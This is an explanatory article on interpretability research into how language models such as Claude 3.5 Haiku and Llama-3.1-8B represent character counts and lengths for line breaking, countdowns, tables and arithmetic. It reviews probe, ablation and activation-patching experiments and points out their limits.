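The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt also shows this decision, without relying on a PCA. The feature with the most influence on the output is a late one that is active when the next word would take the line past its limit. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of " aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a boundary-detecting feature that a boundary head activates. The graph thus shows one feature combining information about the predicted word and the remaining space, as the geometry would suggest.

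Gurnee and colleagues call this a break-predictor feature. They also found break-suppressor features, which are active when the next word only just fits and which lower the probability of a newline. Both come in larger families. To confirm what the features respond to, the researchers plotted their average activity against the characters remaining and the length of the next token. The three types differ as follows:

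| Feature type | Depends on | Active when | Effect on the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary detector | Characters remaining | The end of the line is at a certain distance | Indirect, through later features |
| Break predictor | Characters remaining and next-word length | The next word is too long | Raises its probability |
| Break suppressor | Characters remaining and next-word length | The next word barely fits | Lowers its probability |

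Of the three words above, " aluminum" would probably activate a break predictor, and " silicon" a break suppressor. The word " tin" leaves 4 characters to spare, so a suppressor that responds only to words that barely fit might be inactive.

Training may have produced suppressors because the model would otherwise give a newline too much probability near the end of a line, even when the next word fits. Boundary detectors are active there whatever comes next, and in training text a newline is often close. If these signals raise the probability of a newline on their own, something has to lower that probability when the next word fits exactly. This explanation is a guess that the researchers do not test.

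Haiku's vocabulary also has tokens with no width, such as one that marks the first letter of the next token as a capital. In a prompt that called for "Aluminum" instead of "aluminum", this marker would come before the word, and the two would have to stay together. Break predictors are sometimes active on such a marker when the word after it is too long to fit on the line.

### Long words and uncertain predictions

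The mechanism described so far compares the space left with the length of the next token, but lines break between words. Suppose a vocabulary splits " counterintuitive" into " counter" (8 characters, including the space) and "intuitive" (9 characters). If 8 characters remain, the first token fits exactly, and a rule based on its length alone would keep it on the line. But the full word has 17 characters, so the correct next token is a newline. The model therefore has to account for the length of the whole word before it writes the first part.

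Punctuation causes the same problem on a smaller scale. In the Gettysburg example, wrapped at 40 characters, the second line has 29 characters before " continent", which leaves 11. The word takes 10 and the comma takes 1, so they fill the line exactly. At a width of 39, the word would still fit, but the comma would not, and both would have to move to the next line. Gurnee and colleagues write that the model must have some additional mechanism for outputs of several tokens, but that they could not yet see it.

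The plane also uses a single value for the space left, although the model's estimate may be uncertain. If the estimate is 8 characters with no uncertainty, " aluminum" does not fit. If the estimate is instead spread evenly over the whole numbers from 6 to 10, the average is still 8, but the word fits in two of the five cases and the ideal probability of a newline is 0.6.

Uncertainty about the next word is a more common complication. In an invented prompt with 8 characters remaining on the line, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to " tin" and 0.4 to " aluminum". The ideal probability of a newline is 0.4, because " aluminum" does not fit and would have to go on the next line. A rule that used only the most likely word would predict no newline, and so would a rule that used the average length, because " tin" fits and so does a word of the average length, 6 characters.

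In general, a perfect predictor that knew the line width would use the rule

P(newline) = the sum of P(word) over all words with ℓ > r

where P(word) is the probability the word would have if the text had no line breaks. Suppose these probabilities are 0.80 for " aluminum", 0.10 for the British spelling " aluminium", 0.06 for " Al" and 0.04 for " the". With 8 characters remaining, the first two are too long, so the newline should get 0.90, and the probabilities of the two short words should stay as they are.

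Haiku does not appear to follow this rule. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same prompt without newlines, and the two distributions were quite different. If the model had simply moved the probability of all long words to the newline, the short words would have kept their probabilities. Removing the newlines also removes a sign that the text is, say, an email or a scanned article, which could change the words the model predicts, so the test is imperfect. Even so, the difference is hard to reconcile with an exact transfer.

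One possible reason is that the rule is difficult for a transformer to carry out. The output layer computes each token's score separately, and a softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. To give the newline the correct score, the model would have to estimate the total probability of all long words before the output layer had scored any of them. The length of the most likely word is much simpler to represent. No experiment has tested this explanation.

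Besides raising or lowering the newline's score, some break predictors and break suppressors reduce the scores of long tokens in general. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a safeguard for when the model is wrong about the next token, since any other token placed on the line must also be short enough to fit. For example, if " silicon" is wrong with 8 characters remaining, the replacement cannot be " aluminum". The softmax spreads the probability that long tokens lose over all the other tokens in proportion to what they already have, so short words gain as well as the newline.

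## Interventions that test whether the model uses the curve

A quantity can be readable from a model's activations and still have no effect on the output. Suppose the residual stream at "called" were (2, 42, 42), with the character count in both the second and third coordinates, and every later layer gave the third coordinate a weight of 0. A probe on the third coordinate would return the right count, but setting that coordinate to 0 would not change the output. The probe's R² of 0.985 in Haiku therefore doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads.

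Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this mismatch and its reverse in a real network. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches plus one summary token, to count up to 10 black shapes. In the last layers, a probe could decode the total with over 90% accuracy from the activation at a patch containing a shape. But when they replaced that activation with one from an image with a different total, the model's answer stayed the same.

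In the middle layers, probes did worse on these patches, but replacing the activations changed the network's answer. When the researchers replaced the activation at the square in a one-square image with the activation at the same square in an image that also had a rectangle, the network answered 2 instead of 1. They suggest that by the last layers the summary token has already collected the count, so the copies left in the patches no longer affect the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one trained network.

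To show that a model uses a count, an experiment therefore has to change the count. This is why T-Tech calls its probing of open models correlational rather than causal.

### Removing the count from Haiku

The simplest such experiment is ablation. Gurnee and colleagues took the top k principal components of the average activations for each character count and set the activations to zero along those directions at a single early layer. If the columns of a matrix P are k perpendicular unit vectors along these directions, the activation x becomes

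x − PPᵀx

and everything outside the subspace stays as it was. With the stream (2, 5, 0) and a subspace consisting of the second axis, for example, the result is (2, 0, 0).

The researchers removed the count subspace and measured how much the model's loss rose, separately for tokens followed by a newline and tokens followed by anything else. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

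The random subspace is a fairly weak control. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream like Llama-3.1-8B's, a random six-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.15% of a vector's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. The principal components of the averages probably contain much more, and removing that much of the activation could do damage regardless of what it encodes. The split by next token is a better control, because general damage would also raise the loss on ordinary words.

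Gurnee and colleagues warn that other features may share the directions found by PCA. They consider this less likely for the count subspace because it is active on most tokens, which leaves less room for unrelated features.

Ablation does not test the shape of the representation. If Haiku stored the count on a straight line inside the same six dimensions, removing those dimensions would do just as much harm.

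### Replacing one count with another

A more demanding test gives the model a different count and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Gurnee and colleagues did this at the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42. If μ₄₂ is the average activation over all tokens in their dataset with a count of 42, and μ_c is the average for another count c, the new activation is

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

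This keeps whatever is specific to the word "called" and changes only the part that typically goes with the count. The researchers tried a range of values for c, first using the full difference between the averages and then using only its component in the six-dimensional count subspace.

They made the change at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", because the attribution graph showed count features on both. They set the count at "also" to 6 less than the count at "called". The real difference is 7, but being off by one character is minor compared with their probes' typical error of 5.

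With a line width of 50, " aluminum" fits if the count is 41 or lower, or 40 or lower if a full stop follows it. A much lower count should therefore make the newline unlikely. Replacing the count did change Haiku's line breaking, and changing it within six dimensions was enough. Those six dimensions capture nearly all the variance of the averages, so the two versions of the experiment add nearly the same vector, and the small remainder is evidently unnecessary.

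This is stronger evidence than the ablation because damage alone probably wouldn't make the model's decisions match the arithmetic. However, it comes from a single prompt in which the word is only one character too long to fit, so the decision may be easy to change. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this, and repeating the experiment on prompts where the decision is less close would show whether the size of the change in count affects the decision as expected.

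Gurnee and colleagues repeated both experiments on characters remaining, using the two-dimensional subspace that the boundary heads write to. As before, removing the subspace had a large effect only before newlines. In the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true number of characters remaining and added the average for another number, which changed the newline's probability.

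Together, the experiments support the view that the model first counts and then works out how much room is left. A combined experiment would test this link directly by changing the count while holding characters remaining at 8. If the count affects the decision only through characters remaining, the newline's probability should stay at 0.79.

### Inputs that mislead the counting heads

Changing the text can also interfere with the count. Gurnee and colleagues examined the heads that matter for counting in a wider range of documents. In some cases, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended to the string "@@" instead. This string is a marker in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. On such a line, a set of line numbers is between two of these markers and the code comes after the second, so the start of the line may not be the best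 place to count from.

The researchers then put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the model's newline prediction broke down.

To test whether any odd string would do this, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same two positions. Most of the 180 changed the newline's probability moderately from the original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. Half of the strings repeated one character, and their effect was not clearly different from that of the mixed strings. A few strings disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these look like code or separators, such as ">>" and "}}".

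Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to have a larger effect on the newline prediction. This correlation supports the proposed mechanism, and the experiment has the advantage of testing it without editing the model's activations. But strings that look like code may also make the model expect more code, which would lower the newline's probability even if the count were correct. To separate the two explanations, researchers could insert "@@" and restore the heads' original attention pattern. If the newline prediction recovered, the shift in attention would be the cause.

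It is also unclear whether the string distorts the current count, the line width, or both. The researchers describe attention from one newline to the previous one, and Haiku uses such attention to measure the lengths of finished lines. Either error could suppress the newline. In the invented two-circle code for boundary heads, a count of 42 and an incorrect width of 30 give a match of 0.13, compared with 1.00 when 8 characters remain.

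The same string also misled Haiku when researchers explicitly asked it to compare the lengths of two texts in a multiple-choice question. Inserting "@@" into one text changed the answer, regardless of the order of the choices. When the part after "@@" was longer than the other text, the model correctly picked the other text as shorter. These results are consistent with the model measuring the marked text from "@@" onwards.

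Gurnee and colleagues call these inputs visual illusions, after drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. They do not claim a direct analogy with human vision. They suggest that the model may be applying something it learned from git diffs where it does not belong.

### Removing the count from Llama-3.1-8B

Todd and colleagues repeated part of this work in Llama-3.1-8B, using web documents wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters. A linear probe for the character count did best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, compared with the 0.791 that T-Tech found at the same layer. For counts spread evenly from 20 to 150, the range the probe covered, this R² means a typical error of about 14 characters. Three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance of the average activations, whereas in Haiku six components captured 95%.

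They measured performance as line-breaking error, the number of characters by which the model's first newline misses the line width, after accounting for the length of the next word. If the width is 150 characters and the model breaks the line after 120, before a 6-character word, the error is 24. All errors in this test are early breaks, because the lines never run past the width.

At a line width of 150, removing the three components at layer 5 raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. This increase grew with line width, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Replacing the activation along the three components with its average instead of zero gave very similar results. This check is useful because the later layers may never normally receive a value of zero, which could cause errors for that reason alone.

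Todd and colleagues had also trained three probes to read the count's position on an ideal helix, like the spiral staircase described earlier, that makes one full turn every 155 characters. Two probes read the circular coordinates and one read the count itself. In a second ablation, they removed the three directions these probes use. Puzzlingly, the error hardly changed at widths within the probes' training range and rose only on longer lines.

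The best direction for reading a quantity may differ from the direction along which the quantity mainly varies. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (c + n, n), where c is the count and n is unrelated noise. A probe does best by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise. A PCA of the averages picks out the first coordinate, because only that one changes with the count. With n = 10, the two ablations give:

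| Count | Activation | After removing the probe's direction | After removing the PCA direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (30, 10) | (20, 20) | (0, 10) |
| 42 | (52, 10) | (31, 31) | (0, 10) |

After the first ablation, the activation still differs between the two counts, so a later layer can use that difference. The second ablation removes it. Something similar may happen in Llama, though Todd and colleagues did not test this explanation.

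### Training the geometry instead of the output

If the model relies on the curve, making the curve more regular might improve its line breaking. Todd and colleagues tested this by training a small set of added weights in layers 0 to 5 with no penalty for wrong predictions. The penalty depended only on the activations after layer 5, as the three helix probes read them. It had two parts:

penalty = distance of the average for each count from its place on the ideal helix + deviation of the spread around those averages from a chosen target

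The ideal helix was 1.2 times the size of the original curve, and the target spread was half the original, so the training aimed to make the counts less noisy as well as to correct the shape. The baseline was the ordinary further training described earlier, which adjusted the same number of weights in the same layers. Both versions used 1,600 documents with widths from 20 to 150.

Training on the geometry cut the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training cut it to 4.6. The geometric version achieved about 70% of ordinary training's improvement without any feedback on the model's output. When the model had five or more earlier lines to go by, the two versions' errors differed by only about 0.4 characters. After training on the geometry, the ideal helix accounted for 93% of the variance in the relevant activations, up from 69%.

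The training did have access to correct information, because the researchers calculated the true count at every token to determine where each average should go. So the result does not show that a good shape improves the model by itself. To separate the effect of the shape from the effect of supplying correct counts, Todd and colleagues also trained with other targets and in other directions:

| Where the penalty applies | Target | Average error (characters) |
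|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.5 |
| Top three PCA directions | Ideal helix | 13.2 |
| Three random directions | Ideal helix | 10.6 |
| Top three PCA directions | The model's own averages, enlarged | 9.6 |
| Three helix probes | The model's own averages, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Count probe | Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The two circular probes | Ideal circle | 8.2 |
| Count probe | The exact count at each token | 7.9 |
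| Three helix probes | Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Model output | Next token | 4.6 |

The helix did best among the geometric targets, but its lead was small. Training a single probe to return the exact count achieved 90% of the helix's improvement, and evenly spaced points on a line achieved 82%. The helix's lead over the exact count was still larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.1 characters for each. Three random directions achieved nearly half of the helix's improvement, perhaps because the early layers had to compute the count more accurately to represent it in any set of directions.

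The results for the PCA directions are also evidence against the ideal helix as a description of what Llama uses. Removing these directions did the most damage, yet putting an ideal helix in them barely helped. An enlarged copy of the model's own curve did help, and enlarging it further brought the error down to 7.8 characters. Later layers may therefore depend on the curve's irregularities in those directions.

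Training on the geometry also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary training left both scores almost unchanged. A penalty on a few directions doesn't prevent training from damaging other information in the same layers.

### Moving the improved count back into the original model

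If the cleaner curve caused the improvement, copying it into the original model should reproduce most of the improvement. Todd and colleagues ran the original model and replaced its activations along the three helix probes at layer 5 with those of the geometrically trained model. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, about a tenth of the improvement from geometric training. Copying activations from the model with ordinary training also reduced the error to 12.9.

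The added weights were all in layers 0 to 5, so everything they improved had to pass through the activations after layer 5. Replacing all 4,096 dimensions there reproduced the full improvement, with an error of 7.3 characters. The researchers then copied only the directions along which the two models differed most. Copying 16 of these made the error worse, at 16.1, and copying 64 had no effect. Copying 1,024 recovered 68% of the improvement. In layers 14 to 20, copying 64 directions recovered about as much, so the useful changes seem to be spread out at first and more concentrated later.

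A similar experiment on months suggests that training aimed at some directions can help by changing others. Todd and colleagues asked Llama questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which it answers by adding the two numbers. They trained only the circular representations of the inputs, here 6 for June and 4 for the number of months. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training. Copying the improved input representations into the original model gave only 37.3%, but copying the 16 directions that differed most between the two models gave 68.9%.

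Those 16 directions mainly encoded the sum, which the training had not targeted. When the researchers replaced the activations along them with their average over all questions that had the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%. Training on the inputs had led the model to compute the sum more clearly in other directions.

For line breaking, they did not identify what the other directions carry. Line width is a plausible candidate. The original model's high average error comes largely from breaks 40 to over 100 characters too early, far more than the probe's typical error in reading the count. Ordinary training helped most when there were only one to three earlier lines, cutting the error from 32.9 to 6.8 characters. With so few lines, the model may have trouble working out the width, or recognising that the text has a fixed width at all, and a more accurate count would not solve either problem.

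Todd and colleagues also note that activation patching can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. Patching a clean count into a model whose other activations still reflect the noisy count creates such a combination. The small effect of copying the helix therefore doesn't prove that the count is unimportant, and the ablation of the PCA directions is good evidence that it matters.

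### How much depends on the shape

In both models, line breaking relies on a small subspace that contains the count. There is weaker evidence that it relies on a particular curve in that subspace. In Llama, training with the ideal helix beat plain training for the exact count by only 0.6 characters, out of a total improvement of 6.2. The helix also fits poorly on long lines. For counts from 20 to 300, it explains only 18% of the variance in the original model and 34% after geometric training, because the real curve doesn't make a second turn in those three dimensions. Line breaking still improved at these widths.

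The good results for straight-line targets do not show that a straight line would be enough, because training the count probe adjusts one direction and leaves the rest of the curve in place. The heads that compare the count with the line width can still use its bends. Changing the count in Haiku doesn't test what would happen without the curve either, because it moves the activation from one point on the curve to another. The best evidence that Haiku uses the curve's bends comes from the weights of its boundary heads.

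Testing the shape directly would require flattening the curve while keeping the count readable. Todd and colleagues report the effect of removing all three main components in Llama together. Removing only the two that rotate as the count grows would leave a nearly straight scale from which a probe could still read the count. If the error rose about as much as it did when all three were removed, the model would need the bends. If the error hardly rose, the model would be relying mostly on the steady component that remained.

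## The same geometry in other models and tasks

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they must look for its counting mechanism in models with public weights. Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech did this for the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them into lines of up to 150 characters, and labelled each token with its character count.

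### Line breaking in open models

At the end of each line, they checked whether the model's most likely next token contained a newline. Any token containing one counted, because some tokenizers merge newlines with other characters.

| Models | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, Small to XL | 12.3–19.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8% |
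| Gemma-3 | 63.9–75.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 71.1–78.1% |

These scores cover only the places where a line ended. A model that predicted a newline after every token would get 100%, so a model with a high score could still predict many newlines in the wrong places. The error measure that Todd and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B is stricter because it penalises early breaks.

GPT-2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as Pythia-410m, but it got only 19.7% of the newlines right, compared with 63.8% for Pythia-410m. T-Tech concludes that size alone is not enough and that the training data probably matters more, including how much formatted text it contains. This is plausible, since a model is unlikely to learn line breaking if it rarely sees wrapped text. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because GPT-2 and Pythia also have different tokenizers and position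 encodings, and either difference could affect how easily a model counts characters.

Within a family, larger models are more accurate, up to a point. Pythia's accuracy rises by 28 percentage points between 160 and 410 million parameters, but a larger Pythia model reaches only 66.4%. Qwen3's accuracy makes a similar jump between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then levels off. Researchers could test the role of the data directly by training the same network on two collections of text that differ only in whether the lines are wrapped.

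### How the open models represent the count

T-Tech then trained a linear probe for the character count at each layer of seven models. At each model's best layer, they applied PCA to the average activations for each count.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
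| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

If the counts are spread evenly over a line of 150 characters, an R² of 0.868 means a typical error of about 16 characters, and 0.363 means about 35. The error in Haiku was about 5, and always guessing the middle of the line would give an error of 43.

A good probe score does not guarantee good line breaking. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer newlines correctly. It may have a usable count but fail at a later step, such as comparing the count with the line width. Gemma-3-4B has a low R² even though the Gemma-3 models predict newlines well, perhaps because its count lies on a curve that a single direction captures poorly.

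In most of these models, the averages trace a smooth curve in the order of the counts. On the first two components, Llama-3.1-8B's curve turns in the same direction at 99.2% of the steps from one count to the next, and makes one full turn in about 155 characters. In GPT-2, only 57.7% of the steps turn in the main direction, which is little better than chance.

Dictionary features divide the curve much as they do in Haiku. T-Tech looked at the 20 features that varied most with the count in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Their peaks cover almost the whole line. For example, one feature in Llama peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma near 69. Automatically generated descriptions often left out this role, so a researcher who searched them for "position in line" could have overlooked these features.

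The open models' best layers come later than Haiku's. None is among the first two, while Haiku's probe already did well after layer 1. The open models' curves also need fewer dimensions. Three components capture at least 93.9% of the variance in every open model except GPT-2, whereas Haiku's curve needs six for 95%. The open models may need fewer dimensions because they count less accurately. In the simulation with attracting and repelling points, the curve bent less when each point attracted more neighbours, and a model that confuses counts 15 characters apart resembles that case more than Haiku does.

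### The problem with a single line width

Every text in this replication had the same line width, so the count and the characters remaining always added up to 150. A probe could therefore read the characters remaining and subtract from 150 to get the count, and neither its R² nor the PCA would show which of the two it had read.

This could explain why some of the best layers are late. In Haiku, features for characters remaining appear about a third of the way through the model. Gemma-2-9B's best layer is 11 of 42, about a quarter of the way through. The probe there might be picking up a mixture of the two quantities.

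Mixing line widths would separate the count from the number of characters remaining. A count of 80 leaves 20 characters on a 100-character line and 70 on a 150-character line. Todd and colleagues used many widths with Llama-3.1-8B and could still read the count at layer 5, so that model, at least, seems to represent the count itself.

The replication also leaves out the attention heads that compare count and width. Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B on a line-breaking prompt, but the most detailed evidence for such heads in an open model comes from a different task.

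### Three heads that count down

Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The prompt gives the target length, but the model still has to work out how many words it has written and how many remain. For targets of up to 10 words, almost all the sentences were exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was less than 4 words.

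To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in that target. With targets of 7 and 10 words, for example, they selected pairs for which the model's two sentences began with the same six words, and stopped the longer sentence after the sixth. Then they copied activations from the 7-word prompt into the 10-word prompt and measured how strongly the model favoured "telescope" as the next word.

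Copying the activation at "-word", the token after the number, had a large effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none from layer 19 on. By then, attention heads must already have moved the target length to later tokens, since no other part of the model can move it there.

Only three heads in layer 18 write a noticeable amount from "-word" into the sentence. Head 28 peaks fairly early in the sentence, head 24 becomes active around the middle, and head 30 peaks at the end. Their combined output grows smoothly and is largest just before the target. The researchers call them countdown heads. Their ranges overlap, like those of Haiku's boundary heads.

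The plot behind this description can't distinguish a countdown from a measure of progress, because it shows the heads' output against the fraction of the sentence that the model has written. A head that always peaked at 90% would do so with 1 word left in a 10-word sentence and 2 words left in a 20-word sentence. The researchers chose the three heads by the size of their output. Removing these heads and measuring the sentences again would show more directly how much the model depends on them.

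### Target lengths that the model infers

In line breaking, the prompt doesn't state the target length. Dunefsky and colleagues created a similar situation with random strings in base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Each prompt had two strings of equal length between backticks, followed by a third. They recorded where in the third string the model first predicted the closing backtick. Without any intervention, this position was close to the length of the first two strings.

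They then replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings. For example, when these strings had 40 characters and the new activations came from 15-character strings, the model predicted that the third string would end after about 15 characters. Across 45 combinations of lengths, the errors were nearly as small as when the model was given a prompt with the shorter strings. The closing delimiter therefore holds the length of the finished string, just as Haiku's newline tokens hold the width of the finished line. The evidence for this location is stronger in Llama than in Haiku, because changing the stored length changed the prediction to match.

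The model also represents stated and inferred lengths in a similar way. The three countdown heads share one set of key vectors, which the researchers collected from base64 strings, DNA sequences and requests for sentences. They matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length in another kind with the most similar key. The matching lengths lie close to a straight line, with an r² between 0.93 and 0.97. For example, if a 6-word sentence matched a 15-character string, a 12-word sentence would match a string of about 30 characters.

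A fixed conversion rate like this would make sense if the model measured all these lengths in a common unit, perhaps tokens. But the comparison is only a correlation. A direct test would be to copy the key for a stated length to a closing backtick and check whether the model ends the next string at the converted length.

The heads compare the target with the current position much as they do in Haiku. For strings of 5 to 49 characters, the researchers compared the key at the end of the second string with the queries along the third. Keys and queries lie on curves. In heads 24 and 30, the curves line up so that the query at position 30 is most similar to the key for a length of about 30. Head 28 matches each position with a somewhat longer length, so it responds earlier, like the Haiku heads that match a count with a larger width. The similarities also show ringing.

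The evidence for alignment in Haiku came mainly from passing probe directions through the heads' weights, while the evidence in Llama came from the keys and queries that the heads produced on actual prompts. These methods can fail in different ways, so their agreement makes it less likely that either one created the pattern.

### Countdowns in ordinary text

To find other uses of the countdown, Dunefsky and colleagues turned the output of layer 18's attention heads into probes. For the probe for two words before the end, they took the average output at that point in the sentence task and subtracted the average at all other points. They ran such probes on 10,000 excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of text, and on 5,000 chat conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the passages with strong responses, and the researchers picked out the ones they found interesting:

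| Text | What determines the length |
|---|---|
| Cells in plain-text tables | The cells in the row above |
| DNA sequences | Earlier sequences of the same length |
| Tweets quoted in news articles | The usual limit of 280 characters |
| SHA-256 hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint | The format, which always has 64 hexadecimal digits |
| Haikus | The pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |
| Lists of coin tosses | A number stated earlier in the response |
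| Rounded numbers | The number of digits the user asked for |

The tweets and hashes require more of the model than line breaking does. Their length isn't stated in the text and can't be inferred from earlier examples in the document, so the model has to recognise the kind of text and recall its usual length from training. For a tweet in a news article, it has to do this without a clear sign of where the tweet begins.

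This list shows how varied the uses might be, but not how common they are. The researchers chose the examples by hand and did not report how often the probes responded when no end was near. The probes also use the output of every head in layer 18, not just the three countdown heads. Even a strong response does not show that the model's prediction depends on it. The DNA sequences have better support, because finding them led to the repeated-string experiments.

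### Rows and columns in tables

Markdown, a simple text format, separates the columns of a table with vertical bars and the rows with newlines. To determine the current column, a model has to count the bars on the current line, and to determine the row, it has to count the lines since the start of the table. The bar count restarts with every line, like the character count, but each bar adds 1 regardless of the length of the text around it.

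Bassi and Tomar looked for both quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, using 2,000 artificial tables:

| | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 11% | 7% |
| Best probe accuracy, by model | 98.3–99.6% | 74.6–82.1% |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 1 | 1–4 |

They explain the difference by saying that a single token can reveal the column, while the row requires information from many positions. But the same bar separates every pair of columns, so a token can reveal its column only through the contents of the cells. Rows may instead be harder because they have more possible values and the start of the table is further back.

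Bassi and Tomar regard the column result as a replication of Haiku's curve. But if one component captures over 90% of the variance, the averages lie nearly on a straight line, unlike those in Haiku. The result fits the idea that quantities with fewer values need fewer dimensions, but it is weak evidence that the geometry is the same.

They also replaced the part of a token's activation that lies along three principal components with the same part from a token with a different value. This lowered the probes' accuracy far more than doing the same along three random directions. They note that the test shows where the information is concentrated, but not whether the model uses it to write the table.

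### How much of a response is left

Many responses have no target length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in a model's response. The models chose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt could lead to responses of different lengths. Because the input does not fix the remaining length, it isn't strictly an unsupplied variable.

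The main tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B solved school maths problems, the probe was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for guessing the median every time and 44 for estimating the total length at the end of the prompt and then subtracting 1 for each token generated. The activations during the response therefore add some information to the initial estimate. The probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat the subtraction method by more than a token in 13 of them.

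Some of this success can be explained by the topic and phrasing of the prompt. These indicate how long an answer is likely to be, and the probe can pick this up from the activations. At the end of the maths prompts, a regression using only the prompt's length and wording achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median.

Two artificial tasks suggest another shortcut. Merzouk and colleagues asked the models to count from 0 up to a number n, or from n down to 0. For the same n, both responses contain the same numbers, but the probe's error at the end of Llama's prompt was 30 tokens for counting up and 5 for counting down. When counting down, the model writes n first, so the probe may be reading the model's next word rather than an estimate of length.

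The estimate can also rise during a response. In Qwen3-4B, it rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider its answer. At comparable tokens, it fell by 0.7. The model may represent the extra work ahead, or the probe may just have learned to respond to that word.

In a final experiment, Merzouk and colleagues added the probe's direction to Llama's activations at layer 24. The average response length was 227 tokens without the addition and ranged from 155 to 283 with it, depending on its strength and sign. They acknowledge that they did not try random directions for comparison, and that the result does not show that the model normally uses this estimate.

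They did not study the shape of the representation, so their results are compatible with countdown heads but are not evidence for them. They also leave frontier-scale models to future work. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest open model in any of these studies, dates from 2024, so these studies don't show how the most capable models of 2026 keep track of such quantities.

### Numbers that are in the input

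In the prompt "42 + 15 =", both numbers are in the input, so the model doesn't have to count anything. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied such sums in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number a mainly through these coordinates:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This gives a straight line and four circles, or nine coordinates in total. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* illustrates the circles with the number 17. The number's position on each circle depends on its remainder after division by T, which is 1 for T = 2, 2 for T = 5, 7 for T = 10 and 17 for T = 100.

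To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation. Replacing it with the full activation for the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Using only the nine fitted coordinates raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The fit did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so number representations probably have further structure.

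The models add numbers by adding angles. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 42 is at 72 degrees and 15 is at 180. These angles add up to 252 degrees, which is the position of 7, the last digit of 42 + 15 = 57.

Character counts also lie on a curve made of waves, but the waves are much slower. The table below compares the invented two-circle code for counts, in which the circles repeat every 180 and 60 characters, with the four circles for numbers. The values are average cosine similarities over the circles:

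| Pair of values | As character counts | As numbers in a sum |
|---|---|---|
| 42 and 43 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 42 and 52 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 42 and 92 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The slower circles are larger in GPT-J, so treating all circles equally exaggerates the contrast between the two codes. The codes still suit different purposes. Confusing a line of 42 characters with one of 43 seldom changes where the line should break. In arithmetic, an answer that is off by one is wrong, and all numbers ending in 2 behave alike when the model works out the last digit.

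The rotations also happen in different parts of the network. A boundary head always shifts the count by the same amount, so a fixed matrix can do it. In addition, the angle to add depends on the other number, and the model has to multiply coordinates of the two numbers:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

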